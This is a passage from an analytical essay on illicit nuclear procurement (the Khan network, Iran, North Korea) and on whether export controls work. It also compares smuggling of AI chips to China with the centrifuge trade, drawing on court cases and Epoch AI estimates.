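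Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but not while the American president is threatening further attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also reports that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran has reason to fear that its enemies would use inspection data to choose targets, but that does not explain why it has failed to account for the uranium at all.

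*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

If Iran decides to rebuild, it will probably have to buy some materials and components abroad, as it did in 2003. The UN sanctions reimposed in 2025 are supposed to prevent such sales. Russia and China do not accept that those sanctions are in force, so the suppliers most able to help Iran may face little pressure at home to refuse.

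### North Korea in late 2026

North Korea's programme is growing quickly and almost openly. In 2010 Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a plant at Yongbyon and saw a modern hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and they have not returned.

Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes a second enrichment building at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades on two floors. The IAEA also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near the capital, had begun operating in January. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that builders started a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October. North Korea is believed to have a third enrichment site at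 Kusong.

The IAEA identified the second Yongbyon building by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the building under construction. The agency can count buildings this way, but it cannot measure how much enriched uranium the centrifuges produce or rule out a plant that Kim has not shown.

### Could North Korea become the next seller?

RUSI thinks North Korea could use its procurement contacts to export nuclear technology, as Khan did. It has tested nuclear weapons, can enrich uranium and already knows how to buy what it needs from private firms. It also supplied the reactor that Israel bombed in Syria. RUSI counts Libya's uranium as another North Korean export, but the evidence for the Syrian reactor is much stronger.

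North Korea faced little punishment for that sale. In October 2008, about a year after the bombing, the United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of a nuclear deal. A leader who remembers this might expect similar treatment if caught again.

Khan could sell because Pakistani officials left him alone. RUSI doubts that North Korea's system would give anyone the same freedom, which makes a rogue seller there unlikely, but Kim could still order a sale himself. Resolution 1540's ban on non-state traffickers would not cover such a sale, though UN sanctions on North Korea prohibit it.

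Kim has other reasons not to sell nuclear technology. Khan started selling when his laboratory replaced the P-1 and had old machines to spare, while North Korea seems to be adding centrifuges for its own arsenal. It has also found a large customer for conventional weapons in Russia, so it needs the money from a nuclear sale less. There are fewer obvious buyers than in the 1990s. Libya gave up its programme, Syria's new government is cooperating with inspectors, and Iran designs its own machines.

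Iran is North Korea's most worrying possible customer, because it has lost its known plants and might want parts faster than its workshops can make them. No public evidence shows that North Korea has sold Iran any centrifuges. A new sale by North Korea seems less likely than its technical ability alone would suggest, but the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. Khan supplied Iran for years before anyone could prove it, and a North Korean shipment could leave by land through China, where the countries that stopped the ship BBC China have no power to search it.

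## Did export controls drive the trade underground, and were they worth having?

Export controls are much stricter than they were when Pakistan began buying in 1975, yet governments still buy nuclear goods in secret. Critics often argue that the controls push buyers underground, where nobody can watch them, without slowing them down. This argument combines three claims that need separate tests: that controls caused the secret buying, that secrecy made the programmes harder to see, and that controls failed to slow the programmes.

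### Did controls cause the secrecy?

The timing of Pakistan's first enquiries suggests that export controls did not drive the trade underground. S.A. Butt was already lying about his employer in August 1975, when no shared control list covered the inverters he wanted. He had other reasons to lie. Khan was still taking designs from Urenco, and an honest enquiry might have led the consortium to him. India's nuclear test had also made exporters more wary, so Butt could expect some governments to object even to a legal sale.

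Secret attempts to buy centrifuges began before there were any common export rules. According to the National Security Archive, an American diplomat reported in June 1954 that Brazil's research council had secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany to learn about the machines. The Brazilians wanted to buy some from a German firm, but the American occupation authorities refused to allow it. So a buyer may hide its interest wherever a powerful government is likely to object, even without a control list.

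Export controls changed how Pakistan bought. VDT could ship its tubes with the Dutch economics ministry's knowledge. After governments began tightening their rules, Khan's buyers hid components inside larger orders and sent goods through front companies, which raised the price.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that controls had a larger effect, and that Pakistan may have turned to enrichment because American pressure had blocked foreign help with reprocessing. The dates don't fit this well, because Pakistan was looking for centrifuge parts by August 1975 and France did not cancel the reprocessing plant until 1978. Losing the plant may have made Pakistan depend more on enrichment at Kahuta, but it had already decided to try both routes.

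R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, makes a better case that controls on one technology encouraged another. In his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), he describes how opponents of proliferation promoted reactors that were poor at producing plutonium for weapons. Those reactors needed enriched uranium, which at first customers could in practice buy only from major nuclear powers such as the United States. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity, which gave customers another reason to want their own centrifuges. The halt was a commercial decision, not an export control, but it shows how customers may respond when a supplier refuses to sell.

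Iran is the strongest example of controls leading to secret buying. Its officials said they turned to the black market because nobody would sell them the plants they needed. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran could legally have owned an enrichment plant under inspection. The refusals explain why it hid its purchases from other governments, but it also hid them from the IAEA. Iranian officials could fairly reply that telling the agency would have alerted the same governments, though a government planning a bomb would also have hidden its purchases.

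Libya and North Korea would have had enough reason to hide their purchases even without export controls. Libya later admitted that it had wanted a nuclear weapon, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade, so it had to conceal the programme. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme, and ordering parts openly would have contradicted that.

Export controls may have helped create a market for Khan as a seller. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) calls what his network did "second-tier" proliferation. *Coping with the Nuclear Genie*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of that article, describes this as developing countries trading nuclear technology among themselves, so that stopping sales and thefts from developed countries is no longer enough. A government that European firms had turned away had good reason to pay Khan, who had already found ways round such refusals. But Khan's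 workshops imported metal and machines from Europe and Asia, so controls on ordinary industrial suppliers could still affect what he delivered.

### Were secret purchases harder to see?

The answer depends on what the buyer would have done instead of smuggling. Inspectors can learn more about a declared plant, bought openly under safeguards, than intelligence services usually learn about a smuggling operation. But if a government develops its own centrifuges at home, there may be almost nothing for outsiders to find.

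Kemp gives examples of centrifuge programmes developed at home that the United States struggled to detect. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learnt of it about 34 years later, when Russia disclosed it after the Soviet collapse. China began work on centrifuges in 1961, but after its first nuclear test, in 1964, American analysts were convinced that it had no centrifuges. In the 1970s an informant told them that China had used centrifuges to make weapon-grade uranium, but they could not confirm it.

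Foreign purchases, such as Pakistan's order for inverters and North Korea's cargo of aluminium tubes, left more evidence than domestic work. Kemp cites a 2005 American commission on intelligence that found a "disproportionately large volume" of the information on Libya concerned its purchases. American agencies knew little or nothing about the work inside the country. Kemp concludes that Khan's customers were exposed partly because intelligence services were watching Khan. Similarly, Gotthard Lerch, the German member of Khan's network, led investigators to South Africa's secret centrifuge programme.

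However, this evidence often came late. According to the commission's data, Libya's programme went undetected for about 16 years. Kemp thinks Western governments had detected Iran's programme by January 1991, within six years of its start, but the public did not learn of the Natanz plant until 2002. Secret purchases were therefore easier to detect than centrifuge development at home, but much harder to detect than open purchases under inspection.

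### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp argues that export controls can no longer stop a government that wants centrifuges, because nearly all states can now make a basic one without foreign help or any material that controls could cover. His article *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the article, adds that the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

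Kemp writes in his chapter that 17 of the 20 countries started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control. Fourteen developed these machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) also gives 14 in its report on the article, but Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Kemp's chapter is the better source because Jenkins was summarising Kemp's work, though the difference does not affect the argument.

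The programmes were also small and quick. The British and American teams that started in 1960 knew almost nothing about centrifuges and never had more than 15 technical staff, but each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia, the slowest of the countries working alone, took almost six years with no more than six people. The programmes for which Kemp had dates took 25 months on average, give or take 11. Most of this work took place in the 1960s and 1970s, and a team starting today would have better tools and far more published information.

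Kemp therefore wants governments to rely less on supply-side controls, which are meant to stop proliferation by denying technology, and to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. He thinks governments should try to reduce the military threats that lead some states to seek the bomb and, where the motive is status, to ensure that a leader who seeks it is "vilified, instead of worshipped", as he told MIT News. He notes that most countries with centrifuges have never built a weapon, which he credits to international norms and to their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation.

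He would still keep some controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they can limit the spread of better centrifuges and other ways to make a bomb. He also accepts that technical barriers further hinder a state that cannot run a research programme well, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as examples. This is a large concession in the Khan case, because Libya was the network's biggest customer.

The countries in Kemp's chapter had all succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so 14 out of 20 is the share of successful countries that managed without help. It doesn't measure how likely a country is to succeed if it tries. The successes also include Japan, Sweden, Italy and Australia, which had strong industries and might be poor guides to what Libya could do. China and India are better evidence for Kemp's view because both were poor when they began, though they had many more scientists than Libya.

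Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* compares whole weapons projects, including those that failed. Every dedicated project that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have done better, because the technology had become easier. This supports Kemp's belief that politics and organisation matter more than access to equipment. But suppliers also began to tighten their rules after 1970, so the falling success rate is equally consistent with controls that worked.

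### What refusals cost the buyers

Kemp's argument conflicts with Albright and Hinderstein's view that Iran probably needed Khan's network to enrich uranium. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a conference presentation, claims more broadly that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all lacked the ability to make centrifuges and concentrated on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran had centrifuge programmes before they received foreign help, and would almost certainly have succeeded without it.

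Iran's early experience supports Albright and Hinderstein, because its small team took more than ten years to test a P-1 successfully even with Khan's drawings. Kemp could answer that Australia's team was also tiny, and that Khan had sold Iran an incomplete description of an unusually difficult machine. Iran's later models show that it could learn, though from the network's samples and drawings. Without Khan, Iran would probably still have built centrifuges eventually, but perhaps much later than the 2000s.

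There is more direct evidence that refusals delayed buyers. Libya's next known delivery of centrifuges came five years after the UN embargo of 1992. Iran's contractor could not get enough magnets for the modified P-2 centrifuge, and the South African workshop Tradefin gave up making rotors, reportedly because it could not get special steel.

The effect of controls is hard to separate from the buyers' own weaknesses in these cases. Iran may have had other reasons to end the contractor's work, and the South African workshop might have failed even with the right steel. But a refusal sets back an unskilled buyer more, because that buyer cannot easily make the missing part or design around it. American officials had made the same argument about Pakistan in 1981.

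Delay is most valuable when it lasts until the government seeking a bomb changes its mind. *Frustration and Delay*, the title of political scientist Koch's 2019 article on the secondary effects of supply-side controls, describes Libya's experience. After almost 20 years, Libya had spent heavily and had no working plant, which made the programme easier to trade for better relations with the West. Pakistan, however, had a lasting reason to continue because India had the bomb. A few years' delay gave other governments more time to dissuade it, but during much of that time Washington cared more about Afghanistan.

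### Why parts and drawings were not enough

Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, puts more weight on tacit knowledge than on controls. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), he reviewed the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and found that none had shortened its development time significantly, which he blamed on their lack of tacit knowledge.

Some of what Iran and Libya lacked was organisational. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that besides the will to have a nuclear weapon, a country needs uranium or plutonium, scientists, money, and institutions that can build and manage a large construction project. Khan could not ship such institutions to his customers. He later said that the Iranians and Libyans had lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

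Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains how the stolen designs caused problems. Khan had taken designs for a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. They were incomplete and inaccurate, and didn't include why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped the simpler centrifuge it had been planning and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to suit Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler, domestically developed machines.

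On those figures, Khan's theft delayed Pakistan by about four years. That estimate is probably too high. The two-year average comes largely from countries with more industry, and Pakistan might have needed longer even for a simple design. Pakistan also first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than three years after its first known enquiry. Still, the comparison is good reason to doubt that stolen plans saved Pakistan as much time as Khan claimed.

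Kemp's exceptions also support Montgomery's emphasis on skill. Kemp thinks only South Africa and Iraq received foreign help that was both sound and early enough to bring forward when they could have had useful centrifuges. In both cases the help came from experienced German engineers, not Khan. A government trying to slow a programme may therefore gain more by keeping a few specialists at home than by stopping many shipments of parts.

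Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. The programmes were slow, and the network's repeated use of the same parts gave governments clues that helped them track shipments, strengthen controls and sabotage Iranian machines. His examples include Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's enrichment programme.

This account describes the first decade or so after a sale well, but it underrates what happened later. North Korea chose the better P-2 design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery is right that Khan did not speed up North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium. But North Korea and Iran both eventually built large enrichment programmes based on his designs.

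### Breaking the network at its hub

In 2005 some analysts argued that only aggressive export controls or a change of regime could stop determined buyers in decentralised networks. Montgomery thought they had misunderstood the networks, and that customers were connected mainly through a central supplier, or hub, such as Pakistan. If governments could persuade the hub to stop, the customers would lose their source. He recommended that governments offer hub states diplomatic, social and economic benefits, make credible threats, and set clear limits on what they would tolerate.

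Nobody has found a comparable seller since Khan's business ended, which broadly supports this advice. But his forced retirement in 2001 did not stop the trade, because Tahir and the workshops could still fill Libya's order. Removing the hub also required cutting Khan off from his partners.

Montgomery's approach works less well against governments that buy for themselves. Iran and North Korea organise their own purchases through many companies, and losing one middleman need not affect the others. Arnold (2017), in *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, argues that policymakers are left reacting to new smuggling methods because they do not consider what drives smugglers to adapt. He proposes studying what protects a network, what makes it vulnerable, and how networks and controls change in response to each other.

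Britain's repeated amendments to its inverter controls are a simple example of such a contest. If buyers adapt in this way, a control may be useful for a year or two and have little effect afterwards. Anyone who studied only the later period would wrongly conclude that the control had never worked.

### Secret buying compared with open sale

The secret programmes were slow, expensive and partly visible, but controls deserve credit for this only if open sale would have been worse. Eliza Gheorghe, a scholar of international relations, comes closest to making that comparison in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues that competition among suppliers makes nuclear weapons easier to get. Sellers fear losing a customer to a rival, so they offer lower prices, better products and looser conditions on use. The buyer's choices also grow quickly with the number of suppliers.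 With ten, it can choose from 210 different groups of four to bid against one another.

A suppliers' cartel takes away this advantage if its members agree not to sell the most sensitive plants and to demand the same safeguards on the rest. In Gheorghe's theory, the great powers can organise an effective cartel when one of them dominates or their rivalry is mild. She thinks the United States and the Soviet Union did so through the Nuclear Suppliers Group from 1975. Countries could buy enrichment and reprocessing plants with few restrictions before then, but sales of such plants fell steeply afterwards.

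Gheorghe tested her theory by tracing who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa also gave up its weapons during that last period. If the early rate had continued, the 40 years after 1974 would have produced about nine new nuclear states instead of three.

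The cartel does not account for all of that large difference. Five of the first seven states were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and there were few powers of that size left to join them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, and many countries relied on American protection. Gheorghe counts only sales of whole plants. Her figures show that this market shrank, but they leave out the components Pakistan was buying at the time to equip Kahuta.

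The alternatives to secret buying differ both in what the buyer gains and in what other governments can see.

| How a state obtains centrifuges | What it gains | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open purchase without safeguards | A complete plant, with training and repairs | The sale, but not necessarily how the state uses the plant |
| Open purchase under safeguards | The same, if it accepts inspections | The plant and its uranium, for as long as inspectors have access |
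| Secret purchase | Parts and drawings at a higher price, usually with little training | Some of the orders, shipments and middlemen |
| Development at home | Its own skills and less dependence on suppliers | Very little |

Selling openly without safeguards would almost certainly have been worse than the secret trade. A legitimate supplier would normally have given Libya's engineers the practical training they never got, as the earlier inverter contract did for Pakistan's engineers.

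The choice between export controls and open sale under safeguards is closer, because a supplier can gain influence over its customer. Montgomery suggests that exports may make buyers dependent, discourage them from making their own equipment, and create chances for monitoring or sabotage. Pakistan, for example, could not finish the French reprocessing plant after France withdrew.

But a supplier loses much of this influence when it completes the plant. The buyer can then expel the inspectors and keep both the equipment and the skills its engineers have learnt. A buyer may also carry on secret work alongside an open contract, as Pakistan did when it bought centrifuge parts while still expecting the French plant. The case for a safeguarded sale is strongest for Iran in the 1980s, when its own programme was very small and foreign staff might have run the plant without sharing all their skills.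 Such a sale to Libya, which wanted a weapon, would have been a serious risk.

Export controls were therefore worth having, mainly because they helped keep complete plants and experienced teams off the market. They were much less effective against separate parts, and they made some purchases harder to track than inspected sales would have been. The costs to exporters, such as the orders British officials feared losing to foreign competitors, were real but small compared with the danger of selling a working enrichment plant to a government that wanted a bomb.

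### What evidence could settle the argument?

Pakistan's purchasing records would help most, because they could show what happened after each refusal, including how long the engineers waited, what they paid for a substitute and whether it worked. Since the 1990s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also notified one another of dual-use sales they refused. Researchers with access to those notices could compare them with what inspectors later found in Iran and Libya to see how often a buyer obtained the same item elsewhere. The best test would be to track one type of equipment before and after governments controlled it.

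Even good records would give an uneven picture, because researchers mostly know about programmes that succeeded, were exposed or ended in a confession. A government that considers building centrifuges and decides it would be too difficult may leave no trace, so controls may have prevented more than anyone can count. Programmes that succeed in complete secrecy are also missing, which makes controls look more effective than they are. Jenkins writes that only nine states are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His figure is encouraging, but it depends on how good governments are at finding such work.

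Kemp criticises other analysts for drawing lessons from the latest cases. Smugglers and their customers are more likely to attract attention than engineers working quietly in their own country, so recent discoveries make the black market look more important than it is. His own survey has a different bias, because it lists countries that acquired centrifuges and leaves out those that gave up. Gheorghe includes states that sought weapons but never got them, but she too must miss any that lost interest before telling anyone.

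Libya turned down Khan's first offer in 1984, having decided that the technology was too difficult. This is one of the few known cases of a buyer's decision at such an early stage. The IAEA described it only in 2008, after Libya had given up its programme and members of the network had talked. If Libya had never gone back to Khan, outsiders might never have learnt of the refusal.

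## Does buying AI chips in secret resemble buying centrifuge parts in secret?

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to China. Companies use these chips, many of them designed by the American firm Nvidia, to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, tightened the rules in October 2023. Since that November they have also covered any company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever it operates (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its parent in Shanghai.

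The controls cover chips above set performance levels, and Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed below them. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024, most of them these slower models. BIS restricted one of them, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, but China then limited imports itself.

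In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider sales of two stronger chips case by case. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on volume among the conditions. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment.

Export controls caused secret buying more clearly with AI chips than in Pakistan's case. S.A. Butt was already lying to suppliers in 1975, before any shared control list covered the inverters he wanted. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips openly until the United States stopped them. Allen told a US congressional committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him it was under way by early 2024.

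### Middlemen and false end users

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers, the computers that house the chips, to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer, which press reports identify as Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. They allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, backed by false records, and then have them repacked and sent to China. Prosecutors say the men deceived the manufacturer's inspectors by showing them non-working replicas.

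Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

The only amount prosecutors say reached China in this case is at least $510 million worth of hardware, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The $2.5 billion usually cited in press reports is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The $510 million is more than twice the higher estimate of what Libya paid Khan, before adjusting for inflation. The method was similar to that of Khan's partners, who repacked Libya's centrifuge parts in Dubai under the names of false users.

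Other cases involve third countries. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the arrest of Greg Lui, a company owner accused of using false paperwork and indirect routes to send servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns an alleged plan to ship chips through Thailand. Some middlemen operate in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that Chinese-owned companies there had leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Reselling a chip puts another owner between the manufacturer and the final user, though it is not necessarily smuggling.

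Customs figures, which do not depend on informants or prosecutors, also suggest smuggling through third countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Governments often count goods in transit differently, so even this large gap does not prove smuggling.

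### Sellers and inspectors

A company selling AI chips has more reason to ask about its customers than the Dutch firm VDT had when it sold tubes to Pakistan. VDT won in court because nobody could prove its tubes were made specifically for centrifuges. The chips are plainly on a control list, and the main charge against Liaw carries up to 20 years in prison.

Sellers still earn more if they don't look closely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that chip companies typically lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods. They also sell through server makers and distributors, so they may never meet the final buyer. One broker said a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's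 staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

Few officials are available to catch what sellers miss. In June 2025 CNAS estimated BIS's enforcement budget at about $55 million a year and smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases at about $140 million. The profit figure is rough because it relies on what smugglers told journalists, but the budget figure comes from government documents. The budget had fallen in real terms even after BIS took on the chip controls and new restrictions on Russia. The CIA's operation against Khan was also thinly staffed.

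### How many chips have reached China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and researchers use it to add up different chips. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total AI computing power at the low end, about a third at the median, and more than half at the high end.

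Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, each based on simulations that draw random values for the uncertain quantities. The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege almost 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that number to account for false reports and for chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000.

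The resale estimate multiplies the likely number of sellers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It adds about a fifth for chips that bypass these sellers, which gives a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI blended the two results and gave the diversion estimate more weight because it is based on specific cases.

The diversion estimate depends heavily on two of those cases. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for about 111,000. The evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

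The other weak point is the estimate of how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its plausible range is 10 to 80 per cent. For the same set of known cases, a 10 per cent discovery rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate.

Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates, one by CNAS for 2024 and one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

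| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. The Malaysian customs gap is a better check. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents through that one route alone. The total therefore seems likely to be several hundred thousand, though the evidence cannot show whether it is closer to 300,000 or a million.

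### Using chips and making them

A centrifuge part is useless until the buyer has all the other parts and knows how to put them together. Libya had large quantities of P-2 components in unopened boxes but no rotors. An AI chip arrives finished, often already installed in a server, and Chinese engineers know how to use it. CNAS cites a count of 22 notable AI models that Chinese developers had built on their own by 2025 and for which the training hardware was publicly known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips.

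This favours the smugglers, because they do not have to supply training or years of technical help. It also makes stopping part of the trade less effective. Libya had no plant without rotors, but a Chinese company that loses half its chips can still use the rest.

Advanced AI chips are much harder to make than centrifuges, which helps export controls work. Henk Slebos said he had dealt with perhaps 1,000 European companies on Pakistan's behalf, and Kemp argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge. Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, a fifth as many as Nvidia legally delivered to China that year.

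Tacit knowledge is still a barrier in chip manufacturing. Huawei is building a research centre for chipmaking equipment and has hired many former employees of the leading Western and Japanese suppliers to work there. Iraq similarly relied on experienced German centrifuge engineers. If Huawei's effort succeeds, the controls will lose their main advantage, regardless of smuggling.

The small number of manufacturers also helps governments less once the chips have left the factory. The chips then pass through many server makers, distributors and data centres, any of which can resell them, so governments can watch the factories closely and still not know where the chips end up.

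### Ageing chips and lawful sales

Khan copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s, and Iran and North Korea were still building on them decades later. AI chips lose their value much faster. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To keep a constant share of it, a smuggler would have to move about 2.5 times as much computing power every year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips from a single family with the computing power of two million H100s, three times Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

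The rapid ageing of AI chips helps export controls because a buyer has to keep buying replacements, and each purchase is another chance to catch him. It also makes slow enforcement more harmful. BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case long before prosecutors made their allegations public, and Swiss courts took eight years to deal with the Tinners. In that time, a buyer can get much of the benefit from a smuggled chip. He also keeps any AI model he has trained on it, just as a state keeps its enriched uranium after the centrifuges wear out.

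The size of the lawful trade in AI chips mostly helps smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a diverted order is easy to hide among ordinary ones. Pakistan's early orders were easier to spot. In 1975 a French company could match one of them to a particular Urenco report.

Lawful sales can also take customers away from smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the United States restricted the H20. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the restriction. This is a success if the aim is to reduce smuggling, but not if it is to limit China's computing power, because a legal chip adds as much as an equally powerful smuggled one.

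### Renting computing power

A company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on one in a foreign data centre over the internet. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to do this. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the enrichment service that companies such as Urenco sell to reactor operators. The supplier of that service controls the level of enrichment, whereas the owner of a data centre may know little about what a customer is computing.

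The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the embargoed countries. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Owners or operators of data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get one. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing controls.

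*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold in the government's unit of computing performance. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100 chips, counted across data centres that operate as one. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals legally "contestable", so companies may challenge them.

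The remote-access requirement depends on what the exporter knows, which was also the weakness of the nuclear catch-all control. BIS has tried to reduce this problem by requiring exporters and data centres to check who owns their customers.

The same rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt. The requirement applies whether or not anyone suspects the buyer. Britain did something similar in November 1978, when it began requiring licences for a whole class of inverters, whatever their purpose or destination.

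BIS also acted faster than the nuclear suppliers had. Analysts had pointed out the rental gap by 2023, and BIS closed it about three years later. British officials encountered the dual-use gap in 1976, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt a common list until 1992. The United States could act quickly because it didn't need other governments to agree on the rule, but it needs their help to enforce it.

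Before the rule, renting weakened the controls because Chinese companies could get computing power without smuggling anything. But a rented chip stays outside China, and its owner can cut the customer off. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in a CNAS publication that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them. France had similar leverage over Pakistan's unfinished reprocessing plant. BIS can still permit rentals case by case. If it refuses most of them, some customers may turn to smugglers.

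### Lessons from the Cold War

The closest precedent for the chip controls may be CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Like the chip controls, it targeted a rival great power and covered goods with large civilian markets. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from CoCom.

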